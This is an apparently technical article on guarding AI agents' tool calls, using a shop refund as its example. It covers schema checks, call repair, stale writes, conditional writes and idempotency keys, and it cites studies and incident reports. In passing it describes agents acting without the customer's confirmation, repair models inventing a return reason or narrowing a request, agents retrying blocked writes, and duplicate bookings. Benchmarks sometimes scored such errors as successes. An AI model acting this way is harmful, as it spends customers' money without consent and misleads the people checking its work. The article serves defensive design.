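A dry run carries out a call up to the point where it would change anything, then returns a preview of the effect. If an agent enters 40 for a $40 refund but the tool expects cents, the preview might read "$0.40 to the card used for order 1001", which reveals the mistake. The preview prevents an error only if a person or program compares it with what should happen.

Many services offer no dry run, so Gecko simulates one with language models. One model generates a plausible response from the tool's description, another keeps a running summary of what has changed, and a judge compares the summary with the user's goal. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on multi-step tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successful attempts with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. In both cases it recognised 87.5% of failed attempts and mistook the rest for successes.

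A simulator also has no access to the shop's database, so for customer-service tests, Zhang and colleagues ran reads against the real test records and simulated only the writes. In the refund example, the agent would look up the actual order, and only the payment would be simulated.

### Five faulty refunds

The table lists five faulty calls from the running example, in which the customer returned the $40 item on order 1001. The calls are otherwise correct. Each check runs on its own, and its result is based on the information available to it.

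| Faulty argument | Schema | Record | Source | Second model | Dry run, with someone reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount_cents="forty dollars" | Stops | Passes | Passes | Probably stops | Stops, with an error |
| order_id="1010", a stranger's order | Passes | Stops | Stops if it traces how the agent found the order | Probably stops if it sees both orders | Stops if the preview names the customer |
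| amount_cents=8000, the price of the item the customer kept | Passes | Passes | Stops if it traces which item came back | May stop | Stops if the preview lists the returned item |
| amount_cents=40, meaning $40 | Passes, unless there is a minimum | Passes | Stops if it checks the unit | Probably stops | Stops |
| reason="arrived damaged", which nobody said | Passes | Passes | Stops | May stop | Probably passes, since the payment is right |

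The $80 refund for the wrong item is the hardest of these errors for simple checks to catch, because a guard has to compare the amount with the return to find the mistake. A reader who looks only at the money will miss the invented reason, but a check against the source catches it easily.

### Rejection and repair

When a guard rejects a call, the harness usually returns an error message and lets the model try again. GATS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, extends this to whole tasks. The agent plans the task in Gecko's simulation, receives the errors and the judge's verdict, and can retry up to three times, each time from the same saved starting point. If a plan succeeds, GATS adds it to the prompt of the agent that uses the real tools.

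GPT-4o's accuracy on BFCL rose from 76.93% to 84.62%, and GPT-5.5's from 75.63% to 81.11%. On customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate was already 85.5% and rose less, to 87.9%. Argument checking contributed little to these gains. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, GPT-4o's accuracy on multi-step tasks fell from 72.0% to 70.5%. When they instead removed the judge's feedback on the whole task, accuracy fell to 61.5%. On simple tasks, allowing three retries raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents.

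GATS makes an agent more likely to succeed, but it doesn't prevent a bad final call. If every simulated attempt fails, the agent still uses the real tools, without a plan. A shop would want an agent handling refunds to stop at that point, before issuing one.

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a schema gate directly in front of the tools. The gate drops unknown arguments and rejects calls with missing fields or wrong types. A repair step tries simple rule-based edits, then uses a model to fix the arguments, with at most five repairs per task. The full system solved 49.5% of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 12.2% for an older search method on the same model. The full system also sorts the tools into stages and shows the model only those for the current stage, so the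 gate and repair step account for only part of the improvement.

The same caution applies to *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Its method lets a model try small groups of tools, discards calls that break the schema, and gives the model a final attempt with the tools whose calls passed. This raised the score of the small Qwen2.5-1.5B by 25.1 points when it had 20 tools to choose from, but by 4.6 points with the benchmarks' usual shorter lists. Much of the benefit probably comes from narrowing the list of tools.

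Repairing a rejected call may produce one that the tool accepts but that is still wrong. In an example that Zhe and colleagues present as a success, a user asked for comedy films from 2000 to 2019. The tool rejected the year "2000-2019" because it required four digits, so the repair model sent "2000". The tool then returned only films from 2000, leaving out the other nineteen years the user had asked for.

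The instructions for that repair made this outcome likely. They required exactly one call to the same tool and allowed no plain text, so the model could not make twenty calls or ask the user. The prompt listed the schema, the old arguments and the error message, but did not restate the request. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) goes further and tells its repair model to infer every required field from the conversation, even when the rejected call was empty. If the customer never gave a reason for the return, a model following that instruction has to make one up.

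*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a tool call fits the schema but is still wrong. The researchers damaged tool calls and had a small model repair them. With constrained decoding, 99.0% of the repaired calls fitted the schema but only 86.6% were correct, so about one in eight was valid but wrong. The paper's own method, which allows only small edits to the call and lets the model give up, produced slightly fewer valid calls (97.7%) but more correct ones (93.1%).

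Small edits also help preserve the parts of the call that were already correct. An agent fixing a misspelt reason in a refund call, for example, shouldn't be able to change the amount. In a separate comparison where each method received the same error information, rewriting the whole call caused about 0.19 unrelated changes per case, compared with 0.02 for Hu and colleagues' method.

Repairing calls that only look suspicious is even riskier, because some of them are correct. In *TwinCheck* (Dai and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 195 repairs to its own tool use. Applying all of them made 16 failed tasks succeed and 10 successful tasks fail. A selective rule kept nine of the 16 gains and caused no failures, but Dai and Huang developed it on tasks they had already studied. In another test, judges with neutral instructions accepted only three of 76 proposed repairs and rejected all 35 that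 would have helped.

Dai and Huang's main result provides little evidence about wrong refund amounts, although it looks stronger, with success rising from 45.3% to 58.5% and no observed losses. Every rescue came from deleting the same unnecessary call, which released a car's brake pedal.

The evidence supports the objection when the harness checks a repair only against the schema. A harness can safely turn the text "4000" into the number 4000. If the fix needs a value that nobody has supplied, the agent should ask for it, and any repaired call should go through the record and source checks again.

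### Designing tools that prevent errors

A shop can also make some mistakes impossible by changing the tool. Amounts in whole cents avoid rounding and confusion about decimal points, and the argument's name should include the unit. A narrower tool prevents more mistakes. With refund_returned_item(order_id, item_id), the service looks up the price, so the agent can't refund $80 for a $40 item. The agent could still choose the wrong item, but a record check would then find that the warehouse never received it. The shop would need a separate tool for goodwill payments.

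A service should not treat a missing argument as "all". If the agent leaves out the refund amount or the status filter for returns, the service should return an error.

The description has to agree with the schema as well. *SPRING-5* (2026), which tests automatic repairs to tool documentation, found tools whose descriptions told models to enter "dontcare" in a field that accepted only whole numbers. The models invented a year or sent 0 when they should have left the field out. For eleven of 121 queries that both tested models failed, even a more capable model could not have written a valid, correct call, because seven needed an argument that was missing from the schema and four needed a value that the schema's list of allowed values excluded.

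Even a consistent interface can be hard to use. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* gave models the same 2,748 tasks, such as setting thermostats and creating calendar events, with up to 32 versions of the tools. Every version could produce the same actions, so only the interface changed. Success rates ranged from zero to 97% across models and versions. For two newer closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate varied by 32 percentage points across versions.

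Merging all the tools in an area into one lowered the nine open models' scores by a median of 19 points, while splitting tools more finely changed little. That is a good reason not to build a single manage_order tool that refunds, cancels and changes addresses. A narrower refund tool would limit the damage from an error, but these results don't show that it would make the agent more accurate. Removing descriptions or reordering arguments made little difference to most models.

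Constrained decoding raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 36% to 65% with the merged tools but helped little elsewhere. One sentence explaining how to call those tools helped about as much. On an interface where the agent had to look up the schemas first, a one-sentence explanation raised the success rate from 7% to 52%, while constrained decoding barely helped.

Interfaces that make the agent open a transaction, fill in the values and then confirm were among the hardest to use. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28% with this design, although the newest open models handled it. A shop that wants a preview before every refund may therefore do better to have the harness request it than to give a weak model extra steps. About a hundred of the shop's own tasks should be enough to compare designs, since samples of that size ranked the interface versions in nearly the same order as the full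 set did.

### Can a check establish intent?

There is a simple argument that no check on form can tell whether a call is what the customer wanted:

1. A check on form receives only the call and the schema.
2. The same call can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. A $40 refund on order 1001 is right if the customer wants the money back, and wrong if she asked for a replacement.
3. A check that receives the same input in both cases must treat them alike.
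4. It will therefore either accept the wrong refund or reject the right one.

This rules out relying on schema validation alone, however detailed the schema. The third premise still holds with a better model or a stricter decoder.

A guard can receive more information than the call itself. A source check also reads the conversation, so it can distinguish a customer who wrote "refund" from one who wrote "replacement". But it can only recover the intent that the customer expressed. If two customers with identical records both write "please sort out my return", the source check can't tell whether they want different things. The last stage of ProvenanceGuard handles this by stopping to ask when the request is ambiguous.

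A preview can reveal what a user wants even if the conversation never mentioned it, provided the right person sees the preview. If the shop shows the customer "$40 to your card", she can reply that she wanted a replacement, which gives the agent new evidence. But the preview doesn't help if she doesn't read it. According to his shopping agent, for example, Matt Smith checked out the cart with the 72 eggs himself.

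## Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order

At noon, the support agent reads order 1001. The warehouse has scanned in the returned $40 item and nobody has refunded it yet, so issue_refund(order_id="1001", amount_cents=4000, reason="item returned") is correct. At 12:03, a cashier at one of the shop's branches gives the customer the $40. If the agent makes the same call at 12:05, it will pay her twice. Checking the arguments against the schema, or against what the agent read at noon, would not reveal the problem, because the order number, price and reason are all still correct.

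A call like this is stale: its precondition held when the agent read the record, but no longer held when the agent wrote.

A tool call is premature if the agent makes it before its precondition is met. For example, an agent might issue a refund while the returned parcel is still in the post, or before the customer has chosen between a refund and a replacement.

A late call comes after the allowed period. Suppose the shop gives refunds up to 30 days after delivery. A customer asks for one on day 30, but the agent waits overnight for a colleague to answer a question and issues the refund on day 31. The order hasn't changed since the request, but the refund period has ended.

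Calls are in the wrong order when each would be fine alone but an earlier one stops a later one from working as intended. Suppose a shop pays refunds into a balance on the customer's account, and a customer asks its agent to refund $40 and close the account. If the agent closes the account first, there is no balance left to pay the refund into.

The type of timing error matters mainly because it affects what the agent should do next. If the agent acted too early, it can wait, and if it acted on outdated information, it should reread the order record. Waiting can't fix a late refund, so the agent needs someone with the authority to make an exception. A call made out of sequence may have to be undone before the agent can continue.

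### Acting before the customer has agreed

Some actions require the customer's agreement, which often exists only in the conversation, so the agent can't look it up in the order record. An airline policy in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel a flight, gives a confirmation number and explains that the booking was a mistake. None of this counts as the required "yes", so the agent states which reservation it will cancel and where the refund will go, and makes the cancellation call only after the customer agrees. The extra step is useful because the customer asked to cancel before hearing the terms.

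*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, applies the same standard to agents whose instructions require confirmation. An agent breaks the rule if it looks up a booking and changes it in the same turn, even if it then gives the caller an accurate summary, because the caller had no chance to refuse the change.

Acting without the customer's confirmation seems to be uncommon in tests with recent models. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested FORGE, software that checks each tool call against written rules before the call runs. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In 1,368 retail runs, FORGE blocked 153 calls, 27 of which lacked the customer's confirmation. Those 27 calls came from at most 27 runs, or about 2%. Under FORGE's rules, an earlier "yes" can carry over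 to a later call only if the agent's proposal named the same order and matched the call's arguments, so a customer's agreement to $40 does not cover a call for $80.

An agent can also ask for confirmation too often. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes agents that ask again after the customer has approved the action. The paper's software prompts them to make the tool call instead. A customer who has to say "yes" three times may give up, and near the end of the refund period the extra questions can make a refund late.

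### When one write blocks another

The retail policy in τ²-Bench creates a problem similar to that of the closed account. Once the agent has changed the items in an order, it is not allowed to change that order again. If a customer wants a different size and a new delivery address, the agent has to change the address first. FORGE blocked 15 calls, in 14 of the 1,368 runs, because the agent was trying to change an order that an earlier write had locked.

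The benchmark's own score mostly misses this error. In 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues also found 11 in which the agent changed the address after the items, and nine of these received full marks. The score depends mainly on whether the final database matches the expected one, and the test's address tool accepted the late change. In two further runs, the agent changed an address without asking for confirmation and still received full marks. A high success rate on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent acts at the right time, although these errors were rare.

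A guard on the refund call is too late to help the customer whose account is already closed. The guard needs to be on close_account, which should run only if the shop owes the customer nothing. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* instead has the model check, before an irreversible write, whether the action could block a later request, such as a return that would prevent an exchange on the same order. The model can then keep the call, correct it, ask the customer or stop. This may catch conflicts that no rule-writer thought of, but only if the customer has already mentioned the second request. The rule on close_account works even if the customer has forgotten about the refund.

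Rules about the order of tool calls can also stop some premature calls. For example, a rule might allow a refund only after the agent has looked up the customer's order and found the item "received". But such a rule may cover only past results. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, rules can refer only to tool outputs from earlier steps. An agent that read order 1001 as "received" at noon would still satisfy the rule at 12:05, even if the status had changed since then.

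### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. It can affect any program that reads a record, decides what to do and then writes, if something else can change the record in between. In ordinary software the gap may last a few milliseconds. The gap is longer for an agent because a model has to process the result of the read and generate the next call. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step for a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds. If a person has to approve the call, the gap can last for hours.

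Suppose changes to an order arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that at least one falls in a gap of g seconds is 1 − e^(−λg), which is close to λg when the gap is short. For an order that changes once an hour on average, the chance is about 0.28% for a 10-second gap, 0.003% for a tenth of a second, and 63% for an hour's wait for approval. Many of those changes would be harmless. But real changes don't arrive at random, and a customer who is impatient for her refund is more likely than most to be contacting the shop in two ways at once.

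Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early attempt to measure the problem in agents. Their TOCTOU-Bench contains 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, each needing at least two tool calls. By reading the correct sequence of calls for each task, they judged that 56 contained the gap, meaning that a later call relied on something an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o:

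- Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of plans with the gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the gaps in the correct sequences and 14% in the agent's own. It had only the tools' descriptions to go on.
- Joining two calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks, because the model no longer had to think in between.

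With the remedies combined, the share of executed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why 55 of the 66 plans had the flaw but only 12% of the executed runs did. The figures count runs in which a change could have mattered, whether or not anything changed, so they don't show how often errors occurred.

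The joined tool is the most useful of the three ideas. A shop could have one tool check the warehouse scan and issue the refund, with no model reasoning between the two steps. This works only if the decision needs no judgement. An agent that has to read a complaint and look at a photo to decide whether an item arrived damaged still needs time to reason before issuing the refund.

### Pages that change while the agent thinks

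Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. The cases involve ordinary changes that happen before the agent acts. In one, the agent has to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. It reads a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is thinking, and the checkout page doesn't display the new price. In others, an item sells out, a bid exceeds the agent's limit, or a one-time login code expires before the agent has typed it in.

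All ten agents failed every case involving changed data or an expired code. Three of them avoided the errors caused by pop-ups and moving layouts because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code rather than by screen position, so their clicks still reached a button that had moved. This method doesn't help when the price beside the button changes.

These results show that none of the agents reliably checked again before acting. They don't show how often that causes trouble in practice, because Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes on their own pages to happen while the model was thinking. Some of the cases are also harsh, such as one where the agent has to give the current price of Bitcoin and fails if its answer no longer matches the page. A person reading the price aloud might fail that test too.

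Their remedy is a small program that monitors the page while the model is choosing an action and cancels the action if something relevant has changed. They added it to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times without a failure. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, in which the page changed at a random moment around the time the model was likely to finish, the program missed three changes. Adding a prompt instruction to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because the page changes after the model has looked at it.

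The program can also cancel actions unnecessarily, and the failure count leaves out these cancellations. Many websites constantly refresh advertisements and widgets, and a harmless refresh can cancel an action just as a new price does.

### Agents' sense of elapsed time

A model has no clock of its own, so an agent can't rely on its own sense of elapsed time to decide when to reread an order. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model may have information about how long a task takes a person, and the harness can supply the current time, but the model can't observe how fast it is running or how long it has been writing. In six multi-step tasks, models' advance estimates of their running time were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

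Newer models judge elapsed time much better when they can see timestamps. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had just spent on each of 23 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the session's timestamps and other time cues, and by a factor of 5.38 when it couldn't. Without those cues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short quiz questions. A harness that timestamps every message and tool result therefore gives the agent information it can't reliably work out by itself.

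The agent still has to check the clock. In another test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the time and answered after fifteen. If an agent took that long between reading an order and refunding it, a cashier would have time to refund the customer first.

An agent also has to consider how much time has passed when deciding whether to call a tool. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which a user asks about something the agent looked up earlier, then varied the time since the lookup. The agent might need to check a share price again after an hour, but could answer directly about a published regulation it looked up yesterday. Human annotators chose whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly, and Cheng and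 colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of two rates: how often it called a tool when annotators wanted it to, and how often it didn't when they wanted a direct answer, so guessing scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often in both kinds of case when given timestamps, but didn't get much better at distinguishing when a call was needed. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if the number of messages showed how much time had passed. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

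A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the others, while extra training on similar conversations produced large gains in small open models. All these models are now old, and the *AgentTime* results suggest that current ones read timestamps well when asked about time. Checking again without being asked is harder for them. A shop can avoid relying on the agent to do this by having the harness reject a refund if the agent last read the order more than, say, a minute ago. A cashier could still pay the refund within that minute, so closing the gap completely requires checking the order at the moment the agent's refund is recorded.

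### Three guards at the moment of writing

Databases have long had a way to do this, called a conditional write. The program sends the change and the condition together:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded_cents = 4000
WHERE order_id = '1001' AND version = 17
```

The database finds the order, tests the condition and makes the change as one step, so no other program can alter the order partway through. If the condition fails, the database changes nothing and reports to the harness that the write affected no records. Kubernetes, which manages cloud software, Amazon's DynamoDB database and HTTP, the web's protocol, support similar conditions.

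Refunds are more complicated because the money moves in a payment service outside the shop's database. The shop can use the conditional write to record the refund first, then send the payment only if the write succeeds. A cashier's till that follows the same procedure would then find the refund already on the order.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three possible conditions in a test system called ShiftGuard. In their main example, an agent reads a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) and plans to make it the official copy because it has passed validation. The same logic applies to order 1001, which is at version 17 when the agent reads it.

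The strictest guard blocks the write if anything has changed. The database keeps one counter that goes up with every write anywhere in the system. The harness records the counter's value when the agent reads the order, and allows the refund only if the value hasn't changed.

A version guard checks only the order's own version number, which goes up whenever someone changes that order. The refund goes through if the order is still at version 17.

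A precondition guard checks the facts that justify the refund rather than version numbers. Here, it checks that the warehouse has received the item and that nobody has refunded it yet.

| What happens after the agent reads the order | Any-change guard | Version guard | Precondition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cashier refunds the $40, and the order goes to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
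| A clerk corrects the customer's phone number, and the order goes to version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone edits another customer's order, and order 1001 stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the cashier's refund makes the agent's call wrong. All three guards stop that call, but they differ in how many correct refunds they also stop.

### The ShiftGuard results

Zheng and colleagues built sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone an approved role. In the main test, a script proposed the correct action while a second program made changes just before the write. If a policy ran its check as a separate step, the changes came between the check and the write. Each policy faced 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved harmless changes.

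| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard, with the version held by the harness | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Precondition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than no check, because every change arrived just after it. The 45.5% figure reflects the mix of cases in the test, which had eleven conditions (five elevenths is 45.5%), so a shop should not expect to see the same rate.

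When changes arrived at random times instead, the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In one busy setting where most changes were harmful, 66.0% of writes without a check were unsafe. The separate check did so well there because it came right before the write, after the simulated thinking time. If a payment service doesn't support conditional writes, it is still well worth rereading the order at the last moment.

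The completion figures also need careful reading. No guard should complete every action, because many of the changes made the action wrong. Zheng and colleagues also gave credit for a correct final result when the other program had produced it, so the precondition guard reaches 74.4% although only 54.5% of the proposed writes were safe to make. They counted the remaining blocked writes as lost, but a support agent could read the order again and retry a few seconds later. For an order that rarely changes, the version guard would therefore lose far fewer actions than the drop from 74.4% to 38.1% suggests. In a busy system, a second attempt may run into another change. With sixteen programs writing at once and 70% of their changes harmless, the precondition guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the any-change guard 3.5%.

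The agent can also lock the order, which makes everyone else wait until it has finished. In the main test, locking gave the highest rate of safe completions, 89.8%, because the other program's change had to wait. But a lock is only practical if the agent finishes thinking before taking it. Otherwise a cashier might have to wait at the till for 15 seconds, or for as long as a manager takes to approve the refund.

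### Where the version number comes from

A version guard can fail if the model supplies the version number. Suppose the agent reads order 1001 at version 17 but writes 18 in its call. Before the call runs, the cashier's refund moves the order to version 18. The numbers now match, so the guard lets a second refund through.

When Zheng and colleagues tested actions proposed by three small open models, a version guard that relied on the version number supplied by the model allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. Nearly all of these came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals and had unsafe writes in 14.7% of its decisions. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number faithfully and stayed at or below 1.1%. Larger models would probably copy it correctly nearly every time, but they don't need to, because the harness handles the read and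 can store the version and attach it to the write itself. When the harness did this, the same proposals produced no unsafe writes.

### Conditions missing from the guard

The precondition guard's good results depend on a complete list of preconditions. Zheng and colleagues tested the guard with parts of the list removed. Without the condition on policy approval, 8.0% of the models' proposals led to unsafe writes. The figure was 6.4% without the condition on the operation itself, which checks, for example, that a job has failed before the agent restarts it. It was 4.0% without the check that nobody had already done the action. Removing the condition on data integrity did no harm, but only because another condition happened to cover the same cases.

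They also tried five hazards that their lists did not cover, such as an agent deleting a file just after another job has started using it, or granting a role after the approval has expired. The precondition guard let all five through in every trial. The any-change and version guards stopped three, because those three altered the record that the agent was about to write. The other two changed only separate tables, which the any-change guard's counter did not cover in this test.

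The shop has the same weakness. Suppose the customer asks her bank to reverse the card payment, and the shop stores such disputes in a separate table, so the order stays at version 17. The item is still marked "received" and the shop has not refunded it. All the conditions hold, so the customer gets her money from both the bank and the shop.

Adding the other table to the condition helps, but it may not be enough. For the file that gained a new user, the extra condition stopped the deletion if the other job had already finished registering its use. If the deletion and the registration overlapped, the database could test the condition against a slightly out-of-date version of the table, and the deletion went through in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record first. Locking raised the typical deletion time only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds,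 so the main difficulty is finding every program that needs to use the lock.

A version guard can fail to stop a late action if the deadline passes without changing the record. In ShiftGuard, an approval expired when the second program marked it as expired, which changed the record's version. Many real systems store only a date, so nobody updates the record when day 30 turns into day 31, and the version stays the same. To stop the late refund, the shop has to include the date in the condition and compare it with the database's clock.

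For a $40 refund, a precondition guard that checks the scan, earlier refunds and the date is a sensible choice, because an irrelevant change, such as a corrected phone number, won't delay the refund. For a $40,000 refund, the shop could add the version guard. It will sometimes make the agent reread the order unnecessarily, but it can also catch changes to the order that the precondition guard doesn't check for.

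### What the agent does after a block

After a block, the agent can tell that its write did not happen, whereas after a timeout the write may still be in progress. But the agent may try again. If it rereads the order and attaches the new version number without noticing the cashier's refund, the version guard will let the second attempt through.

The wording of an error message strongly affects whether models retry a blocked action. Zheng and colleagues tested four error messages on 1,839 blocked actions that had become wrong, so any retry was a mistake. When the message said only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. With the current record instead, they retried 26.6% of the time. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message said that a precondition had failed and included the current record, and to 1.6% when it named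 the failed condition.

These were small models, and their retry rates differed widely. Llama-3.2-3B tried again 96.5% of the time after the least informative message, and Phi-4-mini 21.8%. Stronger models may need less explanation, but a better message takes almost no effort to write. "Refund blocked: a cashier refunded this item at 12:03" lets the agent explain the problem to the customer, while "version conflict" mostly prompts it to try again.

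## Duplicate actions and the keys that prevent them

A timeout, unlike a block, doesn't show the agent whether its refund went through. If the refund succeeded but the reply got lost, and the agent repeats the call, the customer gets her $40 twice. Argument checks pass both times because both calls have the right order, amount and reason.

A precondition guard stops the second refund if the order already shows the first. It can't help while the first request is still waiting in a queue, because the order doesn't show a refund yet.

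### What makes an action a duplicate

A duplicate is a second effect where the principal intended only one. Comparing the calls is not enough to find duplicates. If someone orders a coffee through an agent and then asks for the same again for a colleague, they want both orders even though the calls are identical. If an agent opens a ticket called "Refund failed, order 1001", gets a timeout and opens another called "Payment error on order 1001", it has made two different calls for the same purpose.

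In *Stopping the LLM from calling the same tool twice*, Shahin explains that duplicate calls are harder to detect the less alike they are. Software can easily match identical calls, but it needs extra rules to recognise one phone number written in two formats. It is unlikely to catch two different tools that have the same effect, such as an invoice tool that charges a card and a receipt tool that, because of an old design mistake, charges it again. The only duplicates Shahin had seen in practice were identical calls, made by an agent that got stuck in a loop and created seven empty documents. The other cases are hypothetical.

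In July 2026, a clinic's voice agent made both identical and differing duplicate bookings for a caller who had confirmed one appointment, at 9:45. In *Book_Appointment tool calls fired in a single LLM turn after streaming timeout*, duncan reported that the agent made five identical booking calls in one turn. Retell, whose platform ran the agent, found that all five had gone through. The clinic's software checked whether the slot was taken, but all five checks finished before any booking reached the database. The agent then followed its routine of trying the next slot and booked 9:30 and 10:15 as well, so the caller had seven appointments.

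Retell recommended a database rule allowing one appointment per patient, time and treatment room. That would have stopped four of the extra bookings, but not the ones at 9:30 and 10:15, because their times were different. Retell also planned to merge identical calls within a turn, but this would also miss bookings at different times, and it would wrongly merge two identical orders from someone who wants two coffees.

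Google's *روش ایجاد رزرو* (Persian for "method of creating a booking") distinguishes a repeated request from a new request for the same booking. Each request carries a token. If the same token comes in again, the business taking the booking returns the existing booking. If the token is new, the business has to judge whether the customer already has this booking, and if it thinks so, it rejects the request as an overlapping reservation.

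### Where the extra calls come from

A refund usually passes through several pieces of software, and more than one of them may retry after a lost reply. If the agent calls the tool up to three times, the harness tries each call three times and the network library tries each of those three times, one refund can produce 27 requests. The agent's context includes only its own calls, so it may show one attempt when the payment service has already received nine requests.

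Software can also repeat a write when it restarts a task. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, divides a task into steps called nodes. An answer to CxyZyr in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution* explains that LangGraph saves progress only after a node finishes. If the harness crashes after a node has paid a refund but before the node finishes, the node starts again and pays a second refund.

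An approval pause has the same effect even without a crash. Suppose one node refunds the $40 and then asks a manager whether to add a $10 voucher. When the manager answers, LangGraph runs the node again from its first line and issues the refund a second time. LangChain warns in its documentation that this behaviour can create duplicate records. The company advises developers to put writes after the pause or in a separate node, and to make any write before the pause safe to repeat.

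Some developers still run into it. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony asked whether a node could detect that it was resuming. The answer was that LangGraph has no supported way to do this and reruns the node intentionally. One suggested workaround was to store a marker that the work is done. But LangGraph saves a node's changes only when the node finishes, so the developer would have to save the marker somewhere else before the pause, such as in the shop's database. Anthony's team decided to split its nodes.

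The Agent Ledger project, which develops an open-source library meant to prevent repeated calls, lists several GitHub reports of such faults. In one from June 2025, a LangGraph approval flow produced three results for one sensitive call. The project calls this a "triple-execution risk", which doesn't confirm that the action took effect three times. In another, from October 2025, the voice-agent framework LiveKit lost the result of an interrupted call and ran create_reservation again, leaving two identical reservations. The project is promoting its own library and gives each case only a line or two, so the details are uncertain. The frameworks' own documentation is better evidence that the mechanisms behind these faults exist.

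LiveKit's *Async Tools for Voice Agents* uses a refund tool to explain how an interruption leads to a repeated call. If the customer talks over the agent, LiveKit discards the tool's result, but the tool keeps running. An ordinary call also doesn't appear in the conversation while it runs, so the model tends to make it again. In LiveKit's *Duplicate tool calls when user repeats information*, a developer describes an agent that called its appointment tool again each time a caller repeated their name.

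Since June 2026, LiveKit has let developers make a tool reject a second call while the first is running, although it still allows the second call by default. Because the setting compares only the tools' names, it would reject a refund on another order while the first refund was running. It would also allow a repeat of the same refund once the first had finished.

Ignoring identical calls that arrive close together has similar faults. In *Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*, marcelo7 reported that a Google voice model sent the same call twice within moments, creating duplicate calendar events. The workaround was to ignore identical calls made within about three seconds of each other. That would block an intentional second coffee order placed within that time and fail to catch a retry sent after a ten-second timeout.

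Duplicate actions can also occur when two agents work on the same task. A customer who gets no answer in the chat may send an email, and the agent that handles email may request a refund without knowing that the chat agent has already requested one. Each agent calls the tool once, so a limit of one refund per conversation would not prevent the second refund.

### One refund, one key

An idempotency key lets the payment service recognise a repeat without having to guess from the arguments. Suppose the warehouse recorded the $40 item as return 5501. A refund with a key works like this:

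1. The harness creates the key "refund-return-5501" and saves it before it sends anything.
2. It sends the payment service a request to refund 4,000 cents on order 1001, with the key attached.
3. The service looks for the key in its records. It finds none, so it records the key, pays $40 and stores its reply.
4. The reply gets lost, and the harness sees a timeout.
5. The harness sends the same request with the same key.
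6. The service finds the key and returns the stored reply. No more money moves.

Step 3 has to be safe when two copies arrive at the same time. If the service checked for the key and recorded it in separate steps, both copies could pass the check, as the five booking calls did at the clinic.

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe returns its first response again if a request is repeated with the same key and arguments. If the arguments have changed, it returns an error. So if the agent retries the $40 refund under the same key but enters 8000 cents, Stripe doesn't issue a second refund. The key doesn't help if the first request already had the wrong amount.

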